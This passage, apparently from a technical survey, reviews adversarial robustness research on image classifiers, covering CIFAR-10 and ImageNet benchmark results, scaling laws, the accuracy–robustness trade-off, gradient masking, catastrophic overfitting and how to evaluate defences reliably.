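Most later results use AutoAttack, the standard test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. The leading CIFAR-10 score at 8/255 reached 71.1% in 2023, and Bartoldson and colleagues raised it to 73.7% in 2024.

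Later that year, *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised the same network's score to 75.3% without retraining it. The method adds a step that replaces any value close to its internal channel's average over the training images with that average. The rationale is that small variations around the average carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them. The added step has a gradient of zero wherever it replaces a value, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that it masks gradients. They also found gains under black-box attacks, and an attack designed for the new step removed only a little of the improvement. Some of the gain is therefore probably real, but the 75.3% figure is less reliable than the earlier 73.7%.

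*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reached 75.0% with no such addition. This is 31 images out of 10,000 below the MeanSparse score, but clean accuracy is about two points higher. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026), Stalder, Grewe and colleagues combined adversarial training with a preprocessor that adds random noise to the image and then smooths it. Their model scored 74.3%, or 73.0% under a version of AutoAttack that allows for the randomness. They suspect that the smoothing causes some gradient masking too.

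| Year | Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Modified WideResNet | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2024 | Amini and colleagues | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| 2025 | Wu and colleagues | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| 2026 | Stalder and colleagues | 90.1% | 74.3% |

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has hardly changed in two years. When Bunzel (2026) compiled the leaderboard's results for *VanillaBench* in July 2026, the top score was still 75.3% and no listed model was newer than 2024.

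The basic method, without later additions, still scores about what it did in 2017. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small standard network with PGD. It reached 49.1% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack and 44.3% under AutoAttack, and the AutoAttack figure is the same as Pan and Yao found without weight averaging. Much of the progress since 2017 has come from scale. Wu and colleagues' smaller network reached 71.3% after 2,000 epochs and 72.5% after 6,000. A larger network reached 72.2% after 2,000 epochs and 75.0% after 10,000.

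### ImageNet

Robust accuracy on ImageNet has risen faster in recent years. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports new measurements of public models on the same 1,000 images, with perturbations limited to 4/255. A network from 2020 kept 40.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the best of eleven models from 2020 to 2024 kept 53.6%. The eleven models scored between 2.3 and 6.0 points higher under a 100-step PGD attack, and some changed places in the ranking. Comparing a PGD score from one paper with an AutoAttack score from another is therefore risky.

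Scores at the top of the leaderboard are higher. A large transformer from 2023 reached 59.6%, and 62.1% after Amini and colleagues added their step to it. The best result, which is not on the leaderboard, comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). Its transformer with a billion parameters reached 71.0% on 5,000 test images, with a clean accuracy of 83.9%. No later result appears to have passed it.

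Wang and colleagues used more than a billion images from the web. These have captions instead of class labels, so the network learned to match each attacked image to its caption, which a frozen text model had converted into numbers. To save compute, they did most of the training on images shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, with two attack steps. They then trained in two much shorter stages on larger images, with three attack steps. The whole run took about 12 times the compute of the previous best model. By their estimate, training on full-size images with strong attacks throughout would have taken about 250 times as much.

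Their smaller experiments suggest that model size and data help most in combination. Replacing a large network with a "huge" one raised accuracy under PGD by only 0.2 points when they trained on ImageNet's own 1.3 million images, but by 2.2 points when they trained for longer on 13 million images. The larger, more varied dataset also helped by itself, adding 1.4 points with the same network and training length. They saw no sign of the gains levelling off.

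### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues also used their training runs, most of which showed the network each image only once, to predict how far scale could take CIFAR-10. They fitted a formula to the losses that includes the quality of the synthetic images. To measure quality they used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated images as a group with real ones and is zero when it finds no difference. With simplified notation, the formula is

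L = A/Nᵃ + B(1 + F)ᵘ/Dᵇ + E(1 + F)ᵛ

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images and F the FID. L is the TRADES loss on test images under a 40-step PGD attack, and the other letters are fitted constants.

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the dataset grows. The third doesn't depend on either, so it sets a floor on the loss that only better images can lower. Even perfect images would leave a loss of E. The FID of the seven sets of images ranged from 35.5 down to 1.65. If v were 0.1, moving from the worst set to the best would lower the floor by about 23%. Poor images also make the second term larger.

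Image quality also affects how to spend extra compute. When the images are poor, more of it is better spent on a larger network. In a simpler analysis, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted each set of images separately. With the worst images, the best use of ten times the compute was a network about 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as many images. With one of the best sets, the factors were about 3.6 and 2.7.

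The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited, perfect data. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. The study's best model used a little over 10²¹ operations.

The two predictions deserve different degrees of trust. The formula worked well within the range of the experiments, including on image sets that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit. The estimate of 10³⁰ extrapolates about nine orders of magnitude beyond that range, so a small error in an exponent would change it enormously. It also assumes the same training method and type of network, and Bartoldson and colleagues present it as a reason to look for better ones. The plateau follows from the formula's constant term, so the data could determine only its height. Still, the slow progress since 2024 fits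 their forecast that more scale alone would bring only small gains.

### Attacked images that no longer fit their label

Human performance gives some independent support for a ceiling near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 altered images, or 7.3% of the CIFAR-10 test set, had lost their original label. That count excludes altered images that the network still labelled as before, and they estimate that the figure for all attacked images is roughly 10%. In one case, AutoAttack changed a picture of a horse so much that people disagreed with the label "horse", although no pixel value changed by more than 8/255.

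AutoAttack counts such an image as an error unless the model gives the original label. A model that agreed with people on every picture would therefore score about 90%, and could reach 100% only by giving some answers that people consider wrong. On this view, the best current models are about 15 points short of human performance, although they are 25 points short of a perfect score.

The estimate depends on which network the attack targets. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues, which found that adversarial examples fool people more easily when the attacked network is itself robust. As networks improve, an attack can succeed only by changing what the picture seems to show, so invalid images may become a larger share of the remaining errors. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that attacks need to be redesigned to produce only images that still fit their label.

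### More data without adversarial training

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, also fitted scaling laws, but to 36 existing vision models, nearly all with ordinary training. They tested the models on six kinds of visible alteration, such as coloured shapes laid over the picture. The attacker had no access to the weights and no limit on the size of the change. The models' training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Ten times as much data was associated with a 3.2-point lower attack success rate, and ten times as many parameters with a 13.4-point lower rate.

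By their formula for data, the success rate falls from about 36% with the smallest dataset to 23% with the largest. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so the two effects are hard to separate. One of the clearest results concerns data quality. DINOv2, which learned from carefully selected images, had the lowest success rate, 10.3%, although some of its closest rivals had about 155 times as much data.

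Both studies found that data quality matters as well as quantity. But the 2025 figures don't show how much robustness adversarial training adds, and a low success rate against coloured shapes is weak evidence of accuracy under AutoAttack.

### Lost accuracy on clean images

Papers on adversarial training seldom report how an ordinary model would have done on the same task. Bunzel made this comparison for the 186 models on RobustBench, using published results for ordinary networks. For 90 of the models, the published results covered exactly the same architecture.

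| Dataset and limit | Models with an exact match | Mean loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10 but sorts them into 100 classes, and robust models lose far more accuracy on it. The robust and ordinary networks often differed in training data and length, so this is not a controlled comparison. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, made a more controlled one by training the same three ImageNet networks both ways. Ordinary training gave clean accuracies of 80.4%, 81.7% and 82.7%, and they estimated that adversarial training lowered these by about 10%. In the 2026 measurements on 1,000 images, the robust versions scored 74.5%,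 75.3% and 75.8%, which would mean a loss of 6 or 7 points, though the test images differed.

Researchers disagree about whether this loss is avoidable. Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that some of it is unavoidable, because the features that make a classifier accurate can differ from those that make it robust. For example, suppose one feature of the input is always +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. A hundred other features are only weakly related to the label, each averaging +0.3 for one class and −0.3 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1.

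Averaging the hundred weak features gives the right class 99.9% of the time, so a classifier trained the ordinary way will rely on them. But an attacker who can change every number by 0.6 can make each class look like the other, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. The attacker can't reverse the sign of the first feature, so a robust classifier has to rely on that feature, which limits its accuracy to 95%. More data wouldn't remove this trade-off, which comes from the task itself.

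The argument is sound for tasks like this, but it's unclear how closely classifying photographs resembles them. People recognise objects accurately and ignore most small alterations, so better features seem to exist. Yang and colleagues (2020) found that images from different classes in standard datasets are more than twice the usual perturbation limit apart, so in principle some classifier could be both accurate and robust on those images. Pang and colleagues (2022) blamed part of the trade-off on the definition of robustness, which requires the same prediction everywhere in the perturbation set, even where the correct answer changes. The altered horse is an example. It also weakens the argument from distances, because two photographs can be far apart while the images between them have no clear label.

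Results so far suggest that at least part of the loss in clean accuracy is avoidable. Mądry and colleagues' network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, while the 2025 network of Wu and colleagues has 95.8% and is far more robust. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues' model outperformed earlier robust models in both clean accuracy and robustness. Tuning can also affect both. When Wu and colleagues raised β, the weight that TRADES gives to stable predictions, from 2 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1% and accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 71.2% to 70.7%.

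Robust models are still generally less accurate than ordinary ones on clean inputs. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard is 5.9 points below the best ordinary model in clean accuracy, and the most robust ImageNet model is 12.2 points below. Bunzel found only two robust models that beat the ordinary clean accuracy for their architecture, both by 0.4 points, and one of those comparisons substituted a related architecture.

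### The need for more data

Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that learning a robust classifier can take many more examples than learning an ordinary one, whatever the training algorithm. The linear classifier from the previous section helps to explain why. Suppose an input has 10,000 numbers. Each number has a typical value of +1 or −1 for the first class and the opposite value for the second, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 5. A simple way to learn the weights w is to average the training examples, after reversing the signs of those from the second class. As before, the attacker lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁. With ε = 0.5, the averages are approximately:

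| Training examples | Clean margin | Reduction by the attacker | Worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,300 | −10,300 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 7,500 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

A classifier trained on a single example labels almost every clean input correctly, but an attacker can fool it almost every time. The noise in the weights mostly cancels out when the classifier sums over a clean input, but the attacker can exploit the full size of every weight, including the part that is noise. Averaging ten examples reduces the noise enough for the classifier to withstand nearly all attacks. In Schmidt and colleagues' analysis, one example can be enough for ordinary accuracy, while the number needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the number of input dimensions.

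Deep networks show a similar pattern. Amini and colleagues tested a leading CIFAR-10 network, before adding their own step, on both training and test images. Its clean accuracy was 99.2% on training images and 93.3% on test images, a gap of about 6 points. Under a white-box attack, accuracy fell to 93.4% and 73.9%, a gap of nearly 20 points. Much of the robustness the network had learned on training images didn't carry over to new ones.

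Wu and colleagues varied the mix of real and generated training images while keeping the network and the number of epochs the same. Trained on only the 50,000 real images, their smaller transformer kept 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. When 90% of the images were generated, it kept 73.8%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 77.2% to 94.4%, so a shortage of data accounted for much of the apparent conflict between accuracy and robustness in this case. Transformers need more data than convolutional networks such as WideResNets, so the effect on a WideResNet would probably be smaller.

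### Robust overfitting

A shortage of data also contributes to robust overfitting, the decline in test robustness late in training. Rice and colleagues found it in 2020 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a dataset of house numbers, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits on the perturbation. In a typical run, the decline began shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. Ordinary training of deep networks seldom overfits as badly, and developers often continue it until the training loss is close to zero.

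Rice and colleagues tried several common remedies for overfitting, such as penalties on large weights and extra image transformations, but none alone clearly beat stopping training at the right moment. Large amounts of new data seem to work better. Wu and colleagues used 50 million generated images and kept the final version of each network. Their smaller transformer was still gaining robustness between 2,000 and 6,000 epochs.

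Robust overfitting may happen partly because some altered training images no longer fit their labels. Once the network has learned the general patterns, it can reduce the training loss further only by memorising these images. This would explain why softer labels, which leave some probability for other classes, reduce robust overfitting when there is no extra data.

Overfitting also complicates comparisons between training methods. Rice and colleagues found that PGD training with early stopping matched nearly all the improved algorithms published by then. If a new method is compared with the final version of a PGD-trained network, it may look better only because that network was trained for too long.

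## When training hides the gradient instead of removing the errors

Robust overfitting is gradual, and a strong attack on held-out images reveals it. Training on single-step attacks can cause a failure that is harder to notice, in which the training attack stops working but adversarial examples remain. This form of gradient masking makes the model look more robust than it is.

### Two ways to get a low training loss

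Single-step training replaces the worst-case loss with the loss at the one point that FGSM finds:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x + δ_FGSM, y) ]

Tramèr and colleagues point out that two kinds of model can make this quantity small. In a robust model, no alteration in the perturbation set S causes a high loss, so FGSM can't find one. In a model at what they call a degenerate minimum, such alterations exist, but the gradient at the image doesn't lead to them. This can happen because the weights determine both the loss and the direction of the attack, so training can lower the loss by weakening the attack. They compare this to reward hacking, in which a system meets its formal objective in a way its designers didn't intend.

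An example with a single input number shows the difference. Suppose the attacker can choose any alteration δ between −1 and 1, and the loss has this shape:

| Alteration δ | Loss |
|---|---|
| −1 to −0.1 | Flat at 0.25 |
| −0.1 to 0.1 | Falls in a straight line from 0.25 to 0.15 |
| 0.1 to 1 | Climbs in a straight line from 0.15 to 3 |

At δ = 0 the loss rises gently to the left, so FGSM takes a full step to −1, where the loss is 0.25. At +0.5 the loss rises to the right, so an attack that starts there and takes a full step, cut off at the limit, reaches +1, where the loss is 3.

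Taking more steps from zero doesn't help, because PGD moves left until it reaches the flat part, where the gradient is zero, and stops at 0.25. Random starts do help, because 45% of the starting points lie to the right of 0.1, and ten of them would all miss that region about 0.25% of the time. A black-box attacker can also succeed if the loss of some other model slopes up to the right at zero, because that model's gradient sends the attacker straight to +1.

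A robust model with a loss of 0.25 at −1 and no higher loss anywhere would have the same training loss as this one, so the training objective does not favour the robust model.

### Single-step training on ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues found this failure in an Inception v3 network that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had trained on ImageNet. The training attack, Step-LL, takes one step towards the label that the model considers least likely. The limit was 16/256, about four times the usual ImageNet limit today. These are the top-1 error rates, the share of images for which the most probable label is wrong:

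| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| White-box, one gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Transfer from an undefended Inception v4, one gradient step | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| White-box, two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| White-box, one random step and one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The white-box attack did far more damage than the transfer attack to the ordinary network, but less to the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training cut the additional errors caused by the white-box attack by about 90%, from 47.6 points to 4.6. It cut those caused by the transfer attack by only about a third, from 21.8 points to 14.3. The training therefore provided some protection, but much less than one would infer from the white-box attack alone.

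The random step explains much of the discrepancy. Tramèr and colleagues first moved every pixel value up or down at random by half the limit, then used the other half for a gradient step. This attack needed only one gradient, but it raised the error from 26.6% to 64.8%. It also caused more errors than the attack with two gradient steps, so a random direction was a better first step than the network's own gradient.

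A second network, Inception ResNet v2, had the same problem in a milder form. After adversarial training, its error was 21.4% on the white-box single-step attack, 31.0% on examples transferred from Inception v4, and 37.5% when the attack included the random step.

The network could also have learned to recognise the alterations it saw in training without making the attack weaker. To check, Tramèr and colleagues tested the attack's output on other networks. Examples made on the ordinary Inception v3 raised the error of Inception v4 to 39.2%, but those made on the adversarially trained version raised it only to 31.1%. Inception v4 had never seen these alterations, so the lower error means that the alterations themselves had become weaker.

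Kurakin and colleagues knew that iterative attacks still broke their network, but they considered it indirectly protected against black-box attackers because those attacks seldom transferred between networks. Single-step examples transferred better, and the network's resistance to the ones made on itself was a misleading sign of how well it would resist those made on other networks.

### Measuring the curvature

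A single gradient step is reliable only where the loss is close to linear, so Tramèr and colleagues took several measurements to test whether adversarial training had made the loss more curved.

On 1,000 images, a single-step attack achieved 19% of an iterative attack's loss on the ordinary Inception v3 and only 7% on the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training also made the two attacks' alterations less alike. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

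The loss near the images was steep, and its slope was a poor indication of the loss further away. A flat loss could also make an attack weak, because small gradients carry little information, but here the average length of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17.

For each image, they also counted how many mutually perpendicular alterations, all roughly aligned with the gradient, could fool the adversarially trained network. With the larger limits, they found none for about 80% of the images. For most of the others they found at least 90, with the search capped at 100. An average over all images would hide the difference between images where the gradient seems harmless and those where almost any direction roughly aligned with it fools the network.

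*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) plotted the loss along the gradient direction for small CIFAR-10 networks. In an undefended network, the loss rises quickly and stays high, while in a robust one it rises much more slowly. In networks with masked gradients, it rises sharply close to the image and then drops, so a full-size step overshoots the peak.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues had already noticed another odd result, in which the attack apparently helped the classifier. After they trained Inception v3 on FGSM examples, it correctly classified 88.7% of FGSM images with a perturbation limit of 8/255, but only 76.6% of clean images.

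The reason is that FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient. In the linear classifier discussed earlier, the worst alteration is −ε·y·sign(w), so anyone who knows the weights can work out the label y from the alteration's sign. The pattern is more complicated in a deep network, but Kurakin and colleagues argue that a single step is still simple and predictable enough for the network to learn to recognise. They call this label leaking. A label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding one made without it.

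The effect disappeared when the attack didn't use the true label. With Step-LL for both training and testing, accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on altered ones. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, probably because their output is more varied. For training, Kurakin and colleagues recommend aiming the attack at the least likely label or a random one.

This removes the leak but not the gradient masking. The Inception v3 network that Tramèr and colleagues broke had been trained on Step-LL. Kurakin and colleagues measured an accuracy of 3.0% under an iterative version of that attack at 8/255, barely better than the 1.8% of an ordinary network. Accuracy under attack that exceeds clean accuracy is therefore a clear warning, but a network may still not be robust when its accuracy under attack is lower than its clean accuracy.

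### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can also work for many epochs and then suddenly fail. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this catastrophic overfitting. They trained the same CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 8/255 and varied the starting point and size of the FGSM step. They then tested each version with a 50-step PGD attack and ten random restarts:

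| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image, step 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% |

The failure can't be detected from clean accuracy, because the collapsed networks have some of the highest values. Stopping training early preserves some robustness but leaves clean accuracy much lower. To decide when to stop, Wong and colleagues ran PGD on a small batch of training images and watched for a sudden drop in accuracy.

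They suggested that random starts help by exposing the network to alterations throughout S. FGSM from the clean image moves each number by the full 8/255 or not at all, so training never includes anything in between. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tested the suggestion in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* by running ordinary PGD training but pushing every number in the finished alteration to +8/255 or −8/255. The network reached 50.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training, so variety inside S wasn't necessary.

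Their own explanation is that a random start makes the alteration shorter on average, because the FGSM step often partly cancels the random displacement and the projection cuts off anything beyond the limit. With a step of 10/255, each number typically changes by only about 7/255, and FGSM's linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start gave 45.4%, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start.

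If this is right, random starts should only postpone the problem to larger perturbation limits. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that random starts extended the working range from 6/255 to 9/255, but that accuracy under attack was zero at 10/255.

### Penalising misaligned gradients

To see what changes during the collapse, Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. They call this gradient alignment. It equals 1 if the loss is linear within S. In one run, within a single epoch around epoch 23:

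- accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%
- accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%
- gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05

Before the collapse, the PGD loss had never been more than 5% above the FGSM loss, so FGSM had been a good approximation until then.

Even a network with one convolutional layer and four filters collapsed in this way. One of its filters had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, close to its value before the collapse. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't identify the individual filters responsible in deep networks.

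They therefore proposed a general penalty, GradAlign, which they add to the training loss:

E[ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

Here η is a random displacement within S. If the two gradients are (3, 4) and (4, 3), their cosine is 24/25 and the penalty is 0.04. If they are (3, 4) and (4, −3), they are perpendicular and the penalty is 1. The penalty depends only on direction, so the network can't reduce it by shrinking its gradients.

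FGSM training with GradAlign didn't collapse on CIFAR-10 at any perturbation limit tested, up to 32/255, or in runs of 200 epochs. Longer training still reduced robustness slightly, which suggests that robust overfitting is a separate problem from the collapse. GradAlign makes training about three times as slow as plain FGSM training, because the weight update has to differentiate through a gradient.

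The results on ImageNet were less clear. Plain FGSM training didn't collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, the version with a random start collapsed after three epochs while the plain version didn't, the opposite of what happened on CIFAR-10. The experiment was expensive, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion didn't repeat it with enough random seeds to determine whether this difference was due to chance.

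### What the weights do during a collapse

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights of an FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network every 25 batches and found that the collapse took only 75 batches. In a related series saved every 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% between two saves, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The images with the smallest margins for the correct class tended to fail first.

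Pan also compared the collapsing weights with their running average. The averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout. The averaging constant was 0.9995, so the average covers roughly the last 2,000 batches, and 75 bad batches make up less than 4% of it. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness. The training loss therefore has almost no gradient that would bring the weights back.

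This suggests a simple repair. After every epoch, Pan measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images. If it is more than 8 points below its best value so far, the algorithm replaces the current weights with the average. In healthy runs, accuracy never dropped by more than 6.5 points, while in the first bad epoch of every observed collapse it dropped by at least 9.6. The timing of the reset matters. One run recovered and finished with 50.6% under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10 points, the same run reset an epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and finished with 7.9%.

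Pan combined the reset with a single-step method that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and altered images. On CIFAR-10, this method collapsed in two of four runs without the reset and in none of four with it. With the reset, average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.5%, about the same as PGD training with weight averaging. Four runs are too few to show that the reset makes collapse rare, and it was needed in only one of them. The reset also doesn't work for plain FGSM training, because the weight average eventually drifts along with the weights.

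LIET is a safer choice than NuAT, although the two looked equally good in the same paper's CIFAR-10 comparison of fast methods. On CIFAR-100, NuAT reaches only 14.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 26.6% for LIET and 25.4% for GradAlign. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, NuAT reaches 10.2%, LIET 19.9% and GradAlign 17.9%.

Teymourian and colleagues tested a collapsed network with FGSM steps of many sizes and found that accuracy went up and down instead of falling steadily as the steps grew. Accuracy was high at 6/255, near the training limit of 8/255, but much lower at 2/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, meaning that the network has fitted the points where a fixed step lands but still makes errors between those points and the original image. Kurakin and colleagues had seen something similar in 2016. Their networks trained with one fixed limit became robust only at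 that limit, so they started drawing a random limit for each image.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) groups the collapse with backdoor attacks, in which a model learns to give a certain answer whenever a planted pattern appears. On this view, the FGSM alteration acts as the planted pattern, much as in label leaking. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features it had learned to share between classes.

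These accounts are compatible, because a network that recognises the alteration itself no longer needs the features that made it robust and can lose them while its training loss stays low. Pan's account has been tested more. It led to an intervention that rescued a failing run, whereas the loss of shared features could be either a cause of the collapse or a result of it.

### Masking with several steps or TRADES

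Using more attack steps in training makes masking harder, because the gradient has to be misleading at several points, but it doesn't rule masking out. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that "free" adversarial training and two-step PGD training also collapsed, though at larger perturbation limits than FGSM training. Adding GradAlign to two-step PGD prevented the collapse at a limit of 16/255.

TRADES can also mask gradients with some combinations of batch size, learning rate and β, as Li and colleagues show in a 2025 paper cited in Talluri's (2026) review of evaluation methods in *AUTO-ART*. They diagnose this by checking whether the attack has reached a point where small further steps no longer raise the loss, and remedy it by adding Gaussian noise to the training images. The problem is evidently avoidable, since the best TRADES models hold up under AutoAttack, which includes a query attack.

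Gomes compared different networks under increasingly strong attacks. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with a test limit of 8/255. SPSA is a query attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs.

| Training method | Clean | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a limit of 16/255 | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD with a limit of 8/255 | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
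| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5% | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 39.0% |
| Feature Scatter | 87.0% | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 39.0% |

Any multi-step attack exposes the weakness of the FGSM-trained network. The published defences in the last two rows are harder to judge, because FGSM, PGD and a query attack all give similar and reassuring numbers. But there were other signs of a hidden gradient. When Gomes doubled the perturbation limit to 16/255, accuracy under PGD fell from 29.5% to 8.0% for the PGD-trained network, but only from 73.5% to 70.0% for Adversarial Interpolation. With no limit, Adversarial Interpolation still classified 4% of the attacked images correctly, although an effective attack should have left none.

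A penalty intended to improve the loss surface can cause masking. *SOAR* (Ma, Faghri and colleagues, 2020) penalises an estimate of the worst-case loss that uses the slope and curvature of the loss at the image. For a simple classifier that gives the correct label probability p, the slope is proportional to 1 − p and the curvature to p(1 − p). At p = 0.6 these factors are 0.4 and 0.24, but at p = 0.999 both are about 0.001. Training can therefore lower the penalty by making the network extremely confident, which also leaves the attack with almost no gradient.

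Ma and colleagues saw this happen and moved the calculation to a slightly attacked version of the image, where the network is less confident, but this only partly helped. Their network kept 56.1% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 18.3% under an attack from AutoAttack that uses differences between the output scores instead of the usual loss. The accuracy of a PGD-trained network of the same type fell only from 42.9% to 39.0%. They argue that some of the improvement must be real because query attacks didn't reduce accuracy to zero. They may be right, but under the strongest attack their network was much less robust than the PGD-trained network it was meant to improve on.

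### Warning signs during training

The regular attacks on held-out images that reveal robust overfitting also expose most of these failures if they are stronger than the training attack. For single-step training, ten-step PGD on about 1,000 held-out images after each epoch is a reasonable minimum. Three steps are not enough, because during the collapse that Pan recorded, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD broke the network.

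Gradients can give an earlier warning. In Pan's runs, the cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200–300 batches before the collapse. Teymourian and colleagues set the step size by comparing the gradients before and after the step. In their example, the cosine between these gradients began to drop about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. Normal values depend on the network and on which directions are compared, so a sudden fall is more informative than crossing any fixed threshold.

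| Sign | Likely problem | Cure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM is higher than on clean images | Label leaking or catastrophic overfitting | Aim the training attack at the least likely or a random label, and check with PGD |
| The cosine between gradients suddenly falls | A collapse is about to begin | Shorten the attack step, adapt it to the curvature or add GradAlign |
| Accuracy rises under FGSM and falls under ten-step PGD | Catastrophic overfitting | Return to the last good weights or their average, then change the attack or add GradAlign before continuing |
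| Accuracy is lower at a small limit than at the training limit | Epsilon overfitting | Vary the step size between images |
| A random first step does more damage than a gradient step | Misleading gradients at the image | Train with several steps from a random start |
| Accuracy hardly falls when the limit doubles | Masking that also affects PGD | Test with AutoAttack and change the training method if the score drops sharply |
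| PGD succeeds far less often than an attack with a different loss | Masking through TRADES settings or a curvature penalty | For TRADES, change β, the batch size or the learning rate, or add Gaussian noise; for a curvature penalty, compute it where the model is less confident |

Even a regular PGD check can miss a failure. One of Pan's collapsed runs kept high accuracy against ten-step PGD on the held-out images while losing its robustness on the test set, so the finished model still needs a separate, stronger evaluation.

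## Measuring white-box robustness without overestimating it

Checks during training have to be quick, but the finished model needs a longer evaluation. Every attack gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, so the tester's job is to push that bound as low as possible. A sensible order is PGD with more and more steps, then other loss functions, then AutoAttack, and finally an attack designed for that model.

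The tester first restates the threat model, because it determines which attacks count. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner give an example of a complete claim in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*: 90% accuracy under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031 (about 8/255) against an attacker with full white-box access. If the model makes random choices, the claim should also state whether the attacker knows those choices or only their probabilities. An attack that exceeds the stated limit may still be informative, but it doesn't refute the claim.

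### Running PGD until it stops improving

Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of attack steps. If the longer attack causes more errors, the shorter one was too weak. The same check applies to the number of random restarts, and the tester should also try several step sizes. The tester should also attack a similar model without the defence. If the attack fails there too, it probably has a bug. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, trace many misleading results to mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets. Their benchmark, AttackBench, ranks implementations of gradient attacks under identical conditions.

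PGD can also stop improving well below the maximum loss. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran 1,000 PGD steps at seven step sizes on robust networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The loss tended to level off too low whatever the step size. Their variant, Auto-PGD (APGD), reached a higher loss on all of these networks.

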